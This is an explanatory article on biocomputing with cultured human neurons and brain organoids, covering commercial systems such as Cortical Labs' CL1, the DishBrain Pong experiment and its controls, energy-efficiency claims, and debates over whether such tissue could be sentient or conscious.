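# Brain organoids and cultured neurons as computers, and whether they could be conscious

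## Living neurons as computer hardware

Biocomputing is the use of living cells to process information. In the form that has drawn the most attention, a laboratory grows human neurons from stem cells, places them on a chip covered with electrodes, and connects the chip to software. The software sends information to the cells as small electrical pulses and treats their electrical activity as the output. Two companies, Cortical Labs in Melbourne and FinalSpark in Vevey, Switzerland, rent out such systems over the internet. University groups in the United States, Europe, China and Japan work on similar ones.

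Since 2013 biologists have grown small pieces of brain-like tissue to study how the fetal brain develops, what the Zika virus does to it, and how drugs act on human rather than mouse neurons. Using the tissue for computing is a newer aim, and it raises the question of whether the hardware could be conscious, which computer engineers do not usually face. Nearly everybody agrees that neurons can support experience in the right arrangement, but there is no settled account of what that arrangement is.

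### From blood or skin to a dish of neurons

Cortical Labs grows its neurons from small donations of blood or skin. A laboratory bathes the donated cells in chemical factors that return them to a state from which they can become almost any cell type, as Spichak (2026) explains in *Biocomputing*. These cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, keep dividing, so one donation can provide what Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, calls "an indefinite supply of neural cells" in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Stem cells from donated IVF embryos also work, and a few groups grow organoids from small fragments of fetal brain that women donate after a termination, according to *Neural organoids*, a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body.

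*Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), by Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes one method in full. The researchers steer some stem cells towards becoming neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and others towards those of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. They freeze the young cells after 30 or 40 days and thaw them when a chip is ready. They then place a five-microlitre drop containing 100,000 cells of each kind on the chip, in some cases over a layer of 70,000 astrocytes, which are support cells. The chip then stays at body temperature for another 60 days before they run a task on it, and they replace half the nutrient fluid three times a week during that time.

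The neurons grow into a flat layer called a neuronal culture. They make their own connections but do not form the layers or regions of a brain, and the cell types are roughly the ones the laboratory put in.

A neural organoid starts from the same stem cells, but the laboratory directs them less. Suspended with nutrients and growth factors, the cells arrange themselves into three-dimensional tissue that contains several cell types and resembles part of a developing brain. Some protocols guide the cells towards a single region, such as the cortex, while others let several regions form at once. The Nuffield Council describes a typical organoid as the size of a lentil, with several million cells. Those used for computing are often smaller. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) puts current ones at up to about 100,000 cells, and Tom's Hardware's *Human brain organoid bioprocessors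 now available to rent for $500 per month* reported an estimate of 10,000 neurons for one of FinalSpark's. Organoids in culture stop growing at a few millimetres across because they have no blood vessels and the cells in the middle starve. Most resemble fetal brain tissue a few months after conception, so the popular name "mini-brain" overstates how developed they are.

An assembloid consists of two or more organoids of different kinds, fused so that their cells connect. Several groups made the first ones in 2017. Researchers later joined cortical tissue to muscle, and stimulating the cortical tissue made the muscle twitch. In 2025 a group linked four organoids (sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical) to model the route that carries touch and pain signals to the brain.

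The commercial machines use simpler material. Cortical Labs uses flat cultures and FinalSpark uses organoids, though writers often confuse the two. Spichak calls the flat culture in Cortical Labs' Pong experiment a "2D brain organoid", and NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school that hosts Cortical Labs' machines in Singapore, wrote of "brain-like organoids" when it announced them. The difference could matter a good deal to the question of experience, since an organoid has at least some of the architecture of a brain region and a flat culture has almost none.

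### One signal, from sensor to move

The chip under the cells is a microelectrode array, a grid of tiny conductors. In Gizmodo's *This $35,000 computer is powered by trapped human brain cells*, Kagan describes it as "basically just metal and glass". When a neuron fires, the voltage beside it jumps for about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode picks up the jump, and software logs it as a spike. An electrode can also make the neurons around it fire by sending a small current into the culture. Both operations are crude, since Cortical Labs' machine has 59 electrodes for some 200,000 neurons, or about one for every 3,400.

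Zhou and colleagues write the whole system as three functions, one inside another:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the information from the task, e encodes it as electrical pulses, b is the living culture's response, and d decodes the resulting spikes into the output y, such as a move in a game.

Their own experiment makes a convenient example. A software character moves around a six-by-six grid in search of food, which gives off a simulated smell. At each step the program works out where the smell is strongest and reduces the answer to one number: −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead, +1 for right or behind. The encoder e then turns that number into a pulse rate between a chosen minimum and maximum:

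F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

With a minimum of 4 pulses per second and a maximum of 40, which were among the settings that worked best, "left" becomes 4 pulses per second, "ahead" becomes 22 and "right" becomes 40. If a step lasts two seconds, food on the left produces eight pulses, each delivered simultaneously to every electrode in a patch at the centre of the chip. Only the pulse rate, not the location of the pulses, carries information about direction.

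In the next step, b, the pulses make nearby neurons fire. Those neurons excite or inhibit others, and activity spreads outwards in a pattern that depends on the connections between the cells and on what they were already doing, since neurons also fire without any input. Nobody can write b as a formula. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a black box whose settings change with time, past activity and feedback.

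Three regions of electrodes surround the central patch at equal distances, one for each possible move (turn left, go forward or turn right). The decoder d counts the spikes in each region and divides the count by that region's usual background, which the program measures over the 60 steps before the game starts. In an invented example, the left, forward and right regions normally produce 20, 30 and 10 spikes per step, and after the eight pulses they produce 30, 33 and 12. The ratios are 1.5, 1.1 and 1.2, so the character turns left, even though the forward region produced the most spikes.

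The program now scores the move. Reaching the food scores +2 and hitting a wall scores −0.2. The score for any other move is based on how much stronger or weaker the smell has become. After a positive score, the culture receives five regular bursts at 100 pulses per second. After a zero or negative score, it receives random pulses, and each electrode has a one-in-three chance of taking part. The feedback lasts twice as long as the step did. This method is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that neural systems act to keep their inputs predictable. By this principle, a culture should settle into activity that brings regular pulses and drift away from activity that brings random ones.

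This kind of arrangement is a closed loop, in which the neurons' activity changes the task and the result goes back to the neurons as stimulation. The encoder and decoder stay fixed throughout a trial, so Zhou and colleagues attribute any improvement to changes in b, that is, to the culture.

In reservoir computing, experimenters train software instead of the tissue. They use the tissue as a complicated filter, sending signals in, recording the response across many electrodes, and training ordinary machine-learning software to match responses to inputs. This helps if the tissue turns similar inputs into patterns that are easier to tell apart than the inputs were. A group at the University of Bristol used a similar approach to identify Braille letters with FinalSpark's organoids. A robot scanned each letter, the researchers converted the touch signal into pulses, and machine-learning models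 named the letter from the tissue's response. By the Nuffield Council's account, the models were right about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% when the researchers combined data from more of them. Because the training took place in the software, a score on a task doesn't by itself show whether any neurons learned.

### What is on sale

Cortical Labs released its machine, the CL1, on 2 March 2025. It is about the size of a shoebox, according to Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. Besides the chip and a small computer, it contains pumps, filters, temperature control and a gas mixer, which keep neurons alive "for up to 6 months", according to Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1*. One unit costs $35,000, or $20,000 when bought in a rack of 30, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells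 For AI Research*. A unit can house about 800,000 neurons, and the culture that Cortical Labs connected to the shooting game Doom in early 2026 had 200,000, according to Scientific American. Other reports give one figure or the other as the number of neurons inside.

Customers can buy Cortical Labs' machine and grow their own cells, pay the company to run the whole experiment, or rent time on its machines. The rental service, *Cortical Cloud*, lets programmers send Python code to living neurons from a browser. It was open to the general public by the end of April 2026, according to Tarre's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026). Cortical Labs lists no price on the service's public page, and published reports differ. Notebookcheck gave $300 per unit per week, or roughly $1,300 a month. In April, RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells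 in the Cloud* (2026) gave about $2,170 a month, falling to $1,600 for customers who take ten units for six months.

FinalSpark was the first to offer remote access, in 2023. Its Neuroplatform holds organoids in sets of four, with each organoid touching eight electrodes. Users can send pulses to the tissue and expose it to dopamine and serotonin, chemical messengers that brains use in learning and mood (Agarwal, 2025, *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*). Access initially cost $500 a month. By May 2026 universities paid from $1,000 a month plus $1,000 for set-up, and selected projects got free access, according to FinalSpark's *Instant access to human neurons*. By November FinalSpark no longer listed prices and offered either four shared organoids for one user or four dedicated ones for a team. It has given nine universities free use, and the customers it quotes include researchers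 at Bristol, Exeter, Munich and Côte d'Azur. The Nuffield Council reports that users do not have to tell FinalSpark what they intend to do with the organoids.

In March 2026 Cortical Labs announced two "biological data centres", one in Melbourne and one in Singapore with the data centre operator DayOne. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) called both small and said any challenge to mainstream chips was years or decades away. The Melbourne site has 120 CL1 units, each with its own dish of 200,000 neurons, for a total of 24 million. The plan for Singapore was about 1,000 units. In Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*, the company's founder, Hon Weng Chong, said he hoped that site would begin to take shape around September. On 6 August the partners showed a single rack of 20 units at the National University of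 Singapore. DayOne describes the rack as a validation phase before a move into one of its commercial buildings.

Cortical Labs was still growing in October, when it was selling both the CL1 and the cloud service. That month it also presented HIVE, a system that links 15 CL1s to work on a task together (Thompson, 2026, *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*). When the Singapore rack opened, Chong named drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection as possible uses. He also said that the aim was to "uncover the use cases where that advantage matters most", which suggests that the company is still looking for them.

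### Organoid intelligence and the 20-watt brain

Much of the scientific case for these machines comes from organoid intelligence, a research programme that Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues set out in 2023. They want to build biological computers from three-dimensional cultures of human brain cells, connected to electronics through brain-machine interfaces. One aim is to observe learning and memory in living tissue and see how diseases or drugs disrupt them. The other is to build computers that, like brains, learn from few examples, adapt while they run and use little energy, and that could eventually outperform conventional computers.

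Hartung has become rather cautious about biocomputing. He told Spichak that a biocomputer that learns might need several years of training, much as a person does, and that this will limit its uses. He expects the research to bring some of its benefit indirectly, by helping engineers design electronic chips that imitate neurons. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, is more hopeful and thinks that in ten years biocomputers will be far more useful than quantum computers are today.

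Nearly every announcement includes an argument about energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and estimates of its computing power range from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. The American supercomputer Frontier performs about 1.35 × 10^18 operations per second on 24.6 megawatts. Talavera and Ulmann conclude from these figures that the brain is between a thousand and a million times more efficient. FinalSpark (2023) similarly compares the brain's 20 watts with 10 megawatts for equivalent silicon. Agarwal cites a figure from Smirnova and Hartung's group at Johns Hopkins, which suggests that AI's energy use could be reduced by "1 million to 10 billion times."

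All of these numbers are based on a whole adult brain, inside a body that feeds it and keeps it warm. A culture on a chip needs a machine to do that work. Zhou and colleagues measured the power used by 67 CL1 units, taking 96,186 readings over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, slightly more than a brain uses, and 98% of readings fell between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. A CL1 holds 200,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a brain.

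The brain uses about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. The CL1 uses about 0.11 thousandths of a watt, nearly 500,000 times as much. Even at its capacity of 800,000 neurons, it would use more than 100,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain. The cells themselves account for little of this, since 200,000 neurons would need only about 50 millionths of a watt at the brain's rate. Nearly all the rest goes to life support and electronics. One set of pumps could perhaps support a much larger tissue, which would lower the overhead per neuron. But organoids stop growing at a few millimetres, and existing data centres add neurons by adding units, each with its own pumps.

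Buyers care less about power per neuron than about how much work the machine does per watt, and nobody has published that figure. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* criticised the Singapore announcement for giving no benchmark. Zhou and colleagues compare the CL1's power draw with the 579 to 641 watts of a typical workstation with graphics processors. They warn that operations per watt cannot show which is more efficient, because nobody yet knows how to count the operations neurons perform.

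Their own experiment allows a rougher comparison. The cultures were compared on the food-finding task with an artificial neural network that had a hidden layer of eight units, small enough to run on a hobbyist's microcontroller at well under a watt. The cultures with the best settings scored higher than the network after the same number of steps, which is evidence about how much practice a learner needs. Silicon needs far less electricity for this task. The claim that living neurons would use less energy is therefore a forecast about much larger and better-integrated tissue, and the machines now on sale do not yet support it.

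### Consciousness and sentience

People who worry about these systems tend to use "consciousness" and "sentience" interchangeably. Consciousness is having any experience at all, which philosophers describe as there being "something it is like" to be the system. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Any sentient system is therefore conscious, but a system could conceivably be conscious without being sentient if, for instance, it had only a faint impression of brightness that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

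Neuroscientists do not always use "sentience" this way. Kagan and colleagues put the word in the title of their 2022 paper on neurons and the game Pong, but meant something closer to adaptive responsiveness to sensory input. Talavera and Ulmann follow them in reporting that such experiments credit the tissue with "a basic form of sentience" that does not amount to consciousness. That would be a contradiction under the definitions above, but under Kagan's it means only that the cells respond and adapt, which is much easier to establish.

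The distinction between consciousness and sentience matters for how a dish of cells is trained. Scientific American summarizes Cortical Labs' feedback as "chaos was punishment, and order was reward". If the culture has no experience, those words are only labels for two patterns of stimulation. Kagan treats them that way, comparing the question of whether the cells like the game to asking whether a computer likes its reward function. If the culture had experiences but none that felt good or bad, that would be an astonishing discovery, but the random pulses still wouldn't hurt it. The pulses could be punishment in the ordinary sense only if the culture were sentient, and they would then be repeated every few seconds for as long as a customer's program ran.

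Learning does not distinguish between these cases, because the eight-unit program also learned the food-finding task, and few people suppose that it felt anything. The Nuffield Council judges that neural organoids and similar models "currently lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience". Smirnova also describes sentient tissue as not yet existing. Agarwal's article quotes her, but its opening paragraphs refer to "living tissue that can feel pain", which no experiment has demonstrated in a culture or an organoid.

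## The view that a responsive culture is already sentient

In October 2022 the journal *Neuron* published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), which described an experiment in which living neurons appeared to learn the arcade game Pong. The researchers named their system DishBrain and concluded that a single layer of cortical neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". The ten authors included Brett Kagan, whose company, Cortical Labs, later put the CL1 on sale, and Karl Friston of University College London, whose free energy principle shaped the experiment.

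Kagan and his colleagues propose that the cultures meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A system meets this definition if outside signals reach it and its inner workings change so that its responses suit its situation better, even if it feels nothing. Researchers can show that a culture meets the definition by counting spikes and rallies, but it is much less clear how those counts could show that it feels pain.

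*The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (Rouleau and Levin, 2023) instead defines sentience as the capacity for subjective experience, which makes it another name for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the term in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because it is prone to confusion, and he cites Kagan's use of it for mere responsiveness. "Responsiveness" is a good name for the property defined in the DishBrain paper, and it makes the paper's argument easier to follow.

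### Surprise and free energy

Friston's theory starts from the observation that a living thing keeps itself within a narrow range of conditions. A fish spends nearly all its time in water, so the sensations of dry land are improbable for a fish, and a fish that has them often will soon be dead. The theory measures this improbability as surprise:

surprise = −log₂ p(o)

Here o is a sensory input and p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model assigns to it. An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. A system can have high surprise in this sense without being startled.

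Calculating p(o) exactly is often impossible, because the system would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced the input. It can work with a guess about the causes instead. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, write the resulting quantity, the variational free energy, as:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − log₂ p(o)

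The hidden causes are s, the system's current guess about them is q(s), and the best guess that the input allows is p(s|o). D measures the gap between the two guesses and is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Free energy is useful because it also equals the average, under the current guess, of log₂ q(s) − log₂ p(s,o), which can be calculated from just the guess and the model.

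In an invented example, a ball is equally likely to be above or below a paddle. The top electrode pulses with a probability of 0.8 if the ball is above and 0.2 if it is below. The overall probability of a pulse is therefore 0.5, so when one arrives, its surprise is 1 bit. If the system still treats "above" and "below" as equally likely after the pulse, its free energy is 1.32 bits. Revising the guess to 80% "above" lowers free energy to 1 bit, which equals the surprise, and no further revision can lower it. The system can then improve only by acting so that its next inputs are ones its model made probable. Friston calls the whole process of perceiving and acting to reduce free energy active inference.

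Kagan and Friston's group concluded that predictable pulses after a hit and unpredictable ones after a miss should be enough to train neurons, without food, drugs or dopamine. Cortical Labs later used the same kind of feedback in a food-finding task.

### Pong in a dish

The researchers used two kinds of cortical cell in the main experiment. They took one kind from mouse embryos, put about 800,000 cells on each chip and began testing after roughly ten days. They grew the other kind from human induced pluripotent stem cells and put about a million on each chip. The human cells took around 80 days to become active enough for testing. The chip had some 26,000 electrodes on eight square millimetres. The software recorded from 1,024 of them and stimulated the cells through eight.

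The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of those eight electrodes pulsed, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached the paddle's side. Every ten milliseconds the software counted spikes in two sets of "motor" electrodes and moved the paddle up if the first set was more active, or down if the second was. It also scaled the activity of each set, because the group found it hard to grow cultures that were equally active on both sides. As Scientific American explained, the researchers converted the electrical signals into a picture of the game, which the cells could not see.

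When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 75 millivolts, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of 150-millivolt pulses at random places and times, followed by four seconds of rest. The ball then set off in a random direction.

A session lasted 20 minutes, and the analysis compared the first five with the other fifteen. The measure was average rally length, meaning the number of hits per miss. There were 399 sessions in five groups:

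| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Cultures, chips or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human neurons playing the full game | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Mouse | Mouse neurons playing the full game | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Rest | Neurons that received no stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures |
| No cells | A chip holding only nutrient fluid | 80 | 6 chips |
| Simulation | Random noise in software | 38 | 3 random seeds |

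Only the human and mouse cultures improved. The change gave t = 10.44 for the human cells and 6.15 for the mouse cells, and chance would produce either result less than once in ten million tries. Dividing each t by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size of about 0.9 standard deviations for the human cells and 0.6 for the mouse cells. In the last fifteen minutes, both groups beat all three controls, and the human cells did slightly better than the mouse cells.

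Those effects are large by the usual standards of biology, but the human cultures began the session worse than the chips with no cells, so part of their gain was a recovery from a bad start. The skill was also very modest, since a "long rally" in this experiment meant more than three hits. The 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures, and sessions from one dish resemble each other, so a test that treats each session as independent evidence overstates how certain the result is. There is still an improvement, but these problems are reasons to be wary of the very small p-values.

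### What the controls exclude

The chips without cells are a check against the electrodes picking up their own stimulation and the software counting it as neural activity. Kagan and colleagues suspected this had happened in a pilot study, where the controls seemed to be playing too. They changed the software to ignore the motor electrodes whenever it sent a pulse. In a separate control, human kidney cells, which don't fire, also showed no learning.

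The resting cultures show that neurons left alone don't get better at the game over 20 minutes. The simulated paddle moved more than the cultures' paddle but played no better than the other controls, which is evidence against the possibility that stimulated cells hit more balls by accident because they moved the paddle more. Sessions with more long rallies also had fewer missed serves, so the cultures weren't just keeping the paddle in one corner.

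A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. Others received silent feedback, in which a miss brought silence of the same length before the ball restarted in a random direction, and a hit brought no signal. A third set received no feedback, only the ball's position, and the ball bounced off the back wall after a miss. Only the cultures with full feedback improved significantly over the session (t = 7.48), though in the last fifteen minutes those with silent feedback did somewhat better than those with none. Information about the ball's position was therefore not enough for the cultures to improve, and what happened after a miss affected their performance.

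It is harder to say which feature of the consequences mattered, because the random pulses differed from the regular ones in more than predictability. They were twice as strong and lasted forty times as long. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics of the stimulation varied between their conditions, and they list stimulation decoupled from the game as future work. A valuable control would deliver the same random bursts regardless of where the paddle was. If cultures also improved then, the bursts would be changing the tissue without teaching it anything about Pong.

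The evidence for the free energy principle is mixed. The researchers used the entropy of the neurons' firing as a proxy for average surprise. This entropy is highest when a spike is as likely as not in a given tenth of a second. It was lower during play than at rest and jumped after random feedback, as predicted. But after correction for the number of spikes, entropy was even higher when a miss was followed by silence than when it was followed by random pulses, and the cultures learned less from silence. The researchers call these findings supportive but not conclusive. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, in which rapid regular pulses strengthen the connections that were just in use and irregular pulses disrupt them. The Pong result fits that explanation about as well as it fits Friston's.

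The cultures clearly improved within a session, but the researchers found no robust learning across days, and the cells seemed to start again each time. Later experiments have examined in more detail how much the cells learn. To ask whether the cells feel anything, it is enough to suppose that Kagan and colleagues' main result is right and the tissue did adapt to the game.

### Friston's sentient organoid

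Friston (2023) extends the argument from flat cultures to organoids in *The sentient organoid?*, a short commentary on the organoid intelligence programme. He argues that if one accepts the free energy principle, a cell, an organoid and a brain can each be described as keeping its free energy low. On this account, a system that does so by selecting its own inputs is engaged in active inference, which he also calls sentient behaviour.

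Such a system is marked off by a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary made up of the states through which all influence between the inside and the outside has to pass. For an organoid on a chip, the blanket consists of the stimulation it receives and the output that affects its surroundings. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has one, from a single cell to a human being, and that small blankets can assemble into larger ones. Friston's vocabulary therefore applies very widely, even to a lone cell that adjusts its exchange with its surroundings, as the Pong cultures did on a larger scale.

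He uses the theory mainly to explain why organoids might make good computers. A model of the world scores well if it is accurate and if new inputs don't force it to revise its prior expectations very far. Physics links the amount of revision to a minimum cost in energy, so a network that models its inputs economically should also be thermodynamically cheap. Ordinary computers pay an additional price for moving data in and out of memory, which tissue avoids because its connections are its memory. This leads Friston to call brain organoids "the ultimate neuromorphic computer", meaning hardware built on the brain's plan. (The calculation concerns the tissue alone and leaves out the pumps and heaters.)

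Friston's commentary relies on a 1970 theorem, which holds that any system that controls its environment well must contain a reasonable model of it. An animal's brain gets part of that model from evolution, through its inherited anatomy. An organoid inherits much less structure, and Friston leaves open the question of whether it could discover causes in the world from scratch. He thinks DishBrain and an earlier experiment show that cultures can do so "at a minimal level".

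He doesn't claim that an organoid would feel anything. He does point out that the inside of a Markov blanket can't be observed from the outside unless somebody breaches it. His concern is how to work out what cells deep in the tissue are doing from electrodes on its surface, though the point might sound like one about the privacy of experience. An electrode pushed into the middle would solve that practical problem by recording more spikes.

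### The dispute over the word

Friston's commentary appeared on 28 February 2023. The next day, *Neuron* printed an objection to the DishBrain paper from thirty scientists, titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote the letter, and the others commented on it and signed. The scientists described a wave of positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists, and argued that this negative reaction was legitimate. They objected mainly to the conclusion that a layer of neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour.

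Some critics had responded as soon as the paper came out. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre, which collects expert reactions for journalists, that the work was "super cool" but that the cells were showing simple circuit responses. In a commentary, The NESS (2022), a sceptics' group, objected even to the word "Pong", because the network received pulses and produced spikes, and the researchers could have drawn the same exchange as many other games. On this reading, random firing was reinforced when it happened to go the right way, and the ball and paddle existed only for the people watching.

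*Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), the DishBrain team's reply in the same issue, rejected the charge that the team had oversold its work to create a stir. The team said it had meant the word "sentience" to be "deflationary and principled", in keeping with a literature where "surprise" means a quantity of information and a "belief" is a probability distribution. It also said it had posted the results as a preprint in 2021 and, after receiving comments, added a clear definition of sentience to the final version. The team conceded that it had left out some earlier research. That omission matters because the DishBrain paper presents its work as the first demonstration of goal-directed behaviour in a dish, although its reference list includes a 2008 study by Bakkum, Chao and Potter that trained a cultured cortical network on "a goal-directed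 learning task".

Scientists are entitled to give an old word a technical meaning, as physicists did with "work" and "force", but that defence is weaker for "sentience". The paper defines the word in part of one sentence in the introduction, and most people met it in the title, which gives no definition. The researchers also didn't keep the technical sense entirely separate from the ordinary one. They took the definition from a 2020 paper by Friston and two co-authors called *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, and their reply mentions that the same approach supports projects testing theories of consciousness. It was therefore reasonable for readers to think the title had something to do with experience.

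In *The End of Personification*, Van Till and Bunnik (2024) make a more general criticism of how organoids and flat neuronal networks are described. They call it the mereological fallacy, the mistake of crediting a part with something that belongs to the whole, as when people say that a brain, and not a person, decides to go for a walk. The criticism is a fair warning to anyone who writes that neurons "play" or "want", but it can't show that isolated tissue has no experience, because part of the dispute is whether only whole animals can have experiences.

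Both sides of the exchange in *Neuron* wanted clearer terms. The DishBrain researchers suggested glossaries as a first step, and some of them later joined Thomas Hartung, Lena Smirnova and others in calling for an agreed vocabulary. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a statistical summary of all the answers and revise their own over several rounds. A language model would draft the first definitions, so that no single person's view set the starting point, and a weighted vote would decide any terms still in dispute.

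Their most useful suggestion is that authors state whether they are using a term empirically, for something they can measure, or qualitatively, for a subjective perspective. They give "learning" as an example of an empirical term, because changes in behaviour reveal it, and "phenomenal consciousness", meaning experience itself, as an example of a qualitative one, because nobody has a robust measure of it. Under that rule, the 2022 title would have included a label saying that "sentience" meant something measurable. The rule also commits Kagan, who co-wrote both papers, to the view that the Pong experiment did not measure experience.

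### From responding to feeling

The claim that the cultures felt something because they adapted goes beyond what Kagan and colleagues argued. It needs the premise that anything that adapts to its inputs in this way has feelings, which neither the experiment nor the free energy principle supplies.

The argument depends heavily on that premise, as an imaginary box that controls a paddle shows. The box has two settings. With setting A it misses every second ball, and with setting B it misses one ball in ten. After a hit it keeps its setting, and after a miss it picks one at random. Each time it picks A it stays there for two balls on average, and each time it picks B it stays for ten. It therefore soon spends ten balls out of every twelve in B, and its hit rate rises from 70% to about 83%. The box has no model of the ball and no preference for hitting it. It improves because misses can change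 its setting and hits don't. The DishBrain paper's remark about strengthening and disrupting connections would lead one to expect the cultures to improve in the same way. Without feedback the box stops improving, as the cultures did.

Real products come even closer to Friston's description. In adaptive noise-cancelling headphones, a microphone picks up the sound that remains near the ear, a filter adjusts to predict the noise, and a loudspeaker plays the opposite sound, which changes what the microphone picks up next. The headphones revise a model and act on the world to reduce the same error. A thermostat that adapts to how quickly a house warms up would also fit the description, but an ordinary one would not, because it responds without adapting.

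Even the electronics are optional. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Silicon*, survey computing in materials that include light, fluids, springs and DNA. Some of their examples fall short of Kagan's definition. Researchers have used a bucket of water as a reservoir computer, for instance, but there the training changes only the software that reads the ripples, and the water stays as it was. In other devices the material itself adapts, and these have as good a claim to responsiveness as the cultures. (Fischer and colleagues also describe systems that settle into states of low free energy, but that is the free energy of thermodynamics. Friston's quantity depends on a model and a guess.)

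Few people would accept the conclusion that the headphones have faint feelings, and anyone who did would be relying on a general theory of mind rather than on the Pong results. More commonly, people add a theory of consciousness to the free energy principle. *Phi fluctuates with surprisal* uses integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a particular kind of causal unity within a system and measures it by a quantity called Φ. This links the principle to experience, but calculating Φ is rarely feasible for networks of more than about ten elements, and the DishBrain cultures had hundreds of thousands of cells.

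*Playing Brains*, an ethical analysis of DishBrain by Milford and colleagues, draws instead on the neuropsychologist Mark Solms. He holds, roughly, that feeling is how a self-maintaining creature registers whether it is moving towards or away from the conditions it needs to survive. With his theory added, the paper concludes that DishBrain itself may not be conscious but that refined versions might be. Solms's theory at least gives a reason why some errors should feel bad, since an animal that ignores them will die. But it is difficult to apply to the Pong cultures, because missing the ball did not affect whether the cells were fed. A miss brought four seconds of irregular pulses, while the researchers replaced half of the nutrient fluid every two days regardless of how well a culture had played.

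None of this shows that the cultures felt nothing. They differ from the box and the headphones in ways that could matter, most obviously because they are made of living neurons. Someone who thinks the cultures are sentient could revise the definition to count adaptive responses only when living cells produce them. That would exclude the headphones, but it would also remove most of the reason to be interested in Pong, because a culture that never learns to hit the ball is just as alive as one that does.

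## The view that only living things can have experience

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that experience depends on being alive and has little to do with learning a game. On this view, a neuron differs from a pair of adaptive headphones because it constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops. The idea took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently used it to argue that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present course. Cultured neurons are alive, so his argument does not rule out consciousness in them.

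People who connect life with experience can mean different things. Some mean that life is necessary, so nothing lifeless has experience. Others mean that life is sufficient, so everything alive has experience. A third view is that life is necessary but not enough without something else, such as a nervous system. Seth compares life without consciousness to wind without a storm, since every storm involves wind but most wind is not a storm.

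| Claim | Living neurons on a chip | A digital computer that is not alive |
|---|---|---|
| Life is necessary for experience | May have experience, but being alive doesn't show that they do | Has none |
| Life is sufficient for experience | Every living cell has some | May or may not have it |
| Life is necessary, and so is something more | Have experience only if they also have the further ingredient | Has none |

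Seth calls the claim that life is necessary for experience "biological naturalism". Biopsychism, which the German biologist Ernst Haeckel named in 1892, is the claim that all living things are sentient. The view that animals are the only sentient living things, sometimes called zoopsychism, holds that sentience requires both life and something else that animals have and bacteria and plants lack.

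A biopsychist, who believes that all living things feel, even bacteria, can consistently believe that some future robot will feel too. For this reason, the philosopher Evan Thompson's *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022) sets aside the question of robots and asks only whether every organism is sentient. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) similarly notes that theories which trace consciousness to the ability of living things to produce themselves need not exclude digital consciousness. They exclude it only if they also claim that life is necessary for consciousness.

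### Systems that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are alive because of how they are organised, whatever their chemistry. They called this organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. By their definition, which Thompson quotes, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components. The components must "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes" that produces them, and must mark the system off as a distinct unit in space.

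A cell is the standard example. Chemical reactions inside it make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the ingredients together so that the reactions can continue. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which turns raw materials into cars but does not produce itself.

Later researchers concluded that this was not quite enough for life. Chemists can make tiny bubbles whose skin helps form more of the same skin. Such a bubble produces itself and has a boundary, but it has no metabolism and does not respond to its surroundings. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a condition he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits beyond which it would fall apart, and it changes its behaviour accordingly.

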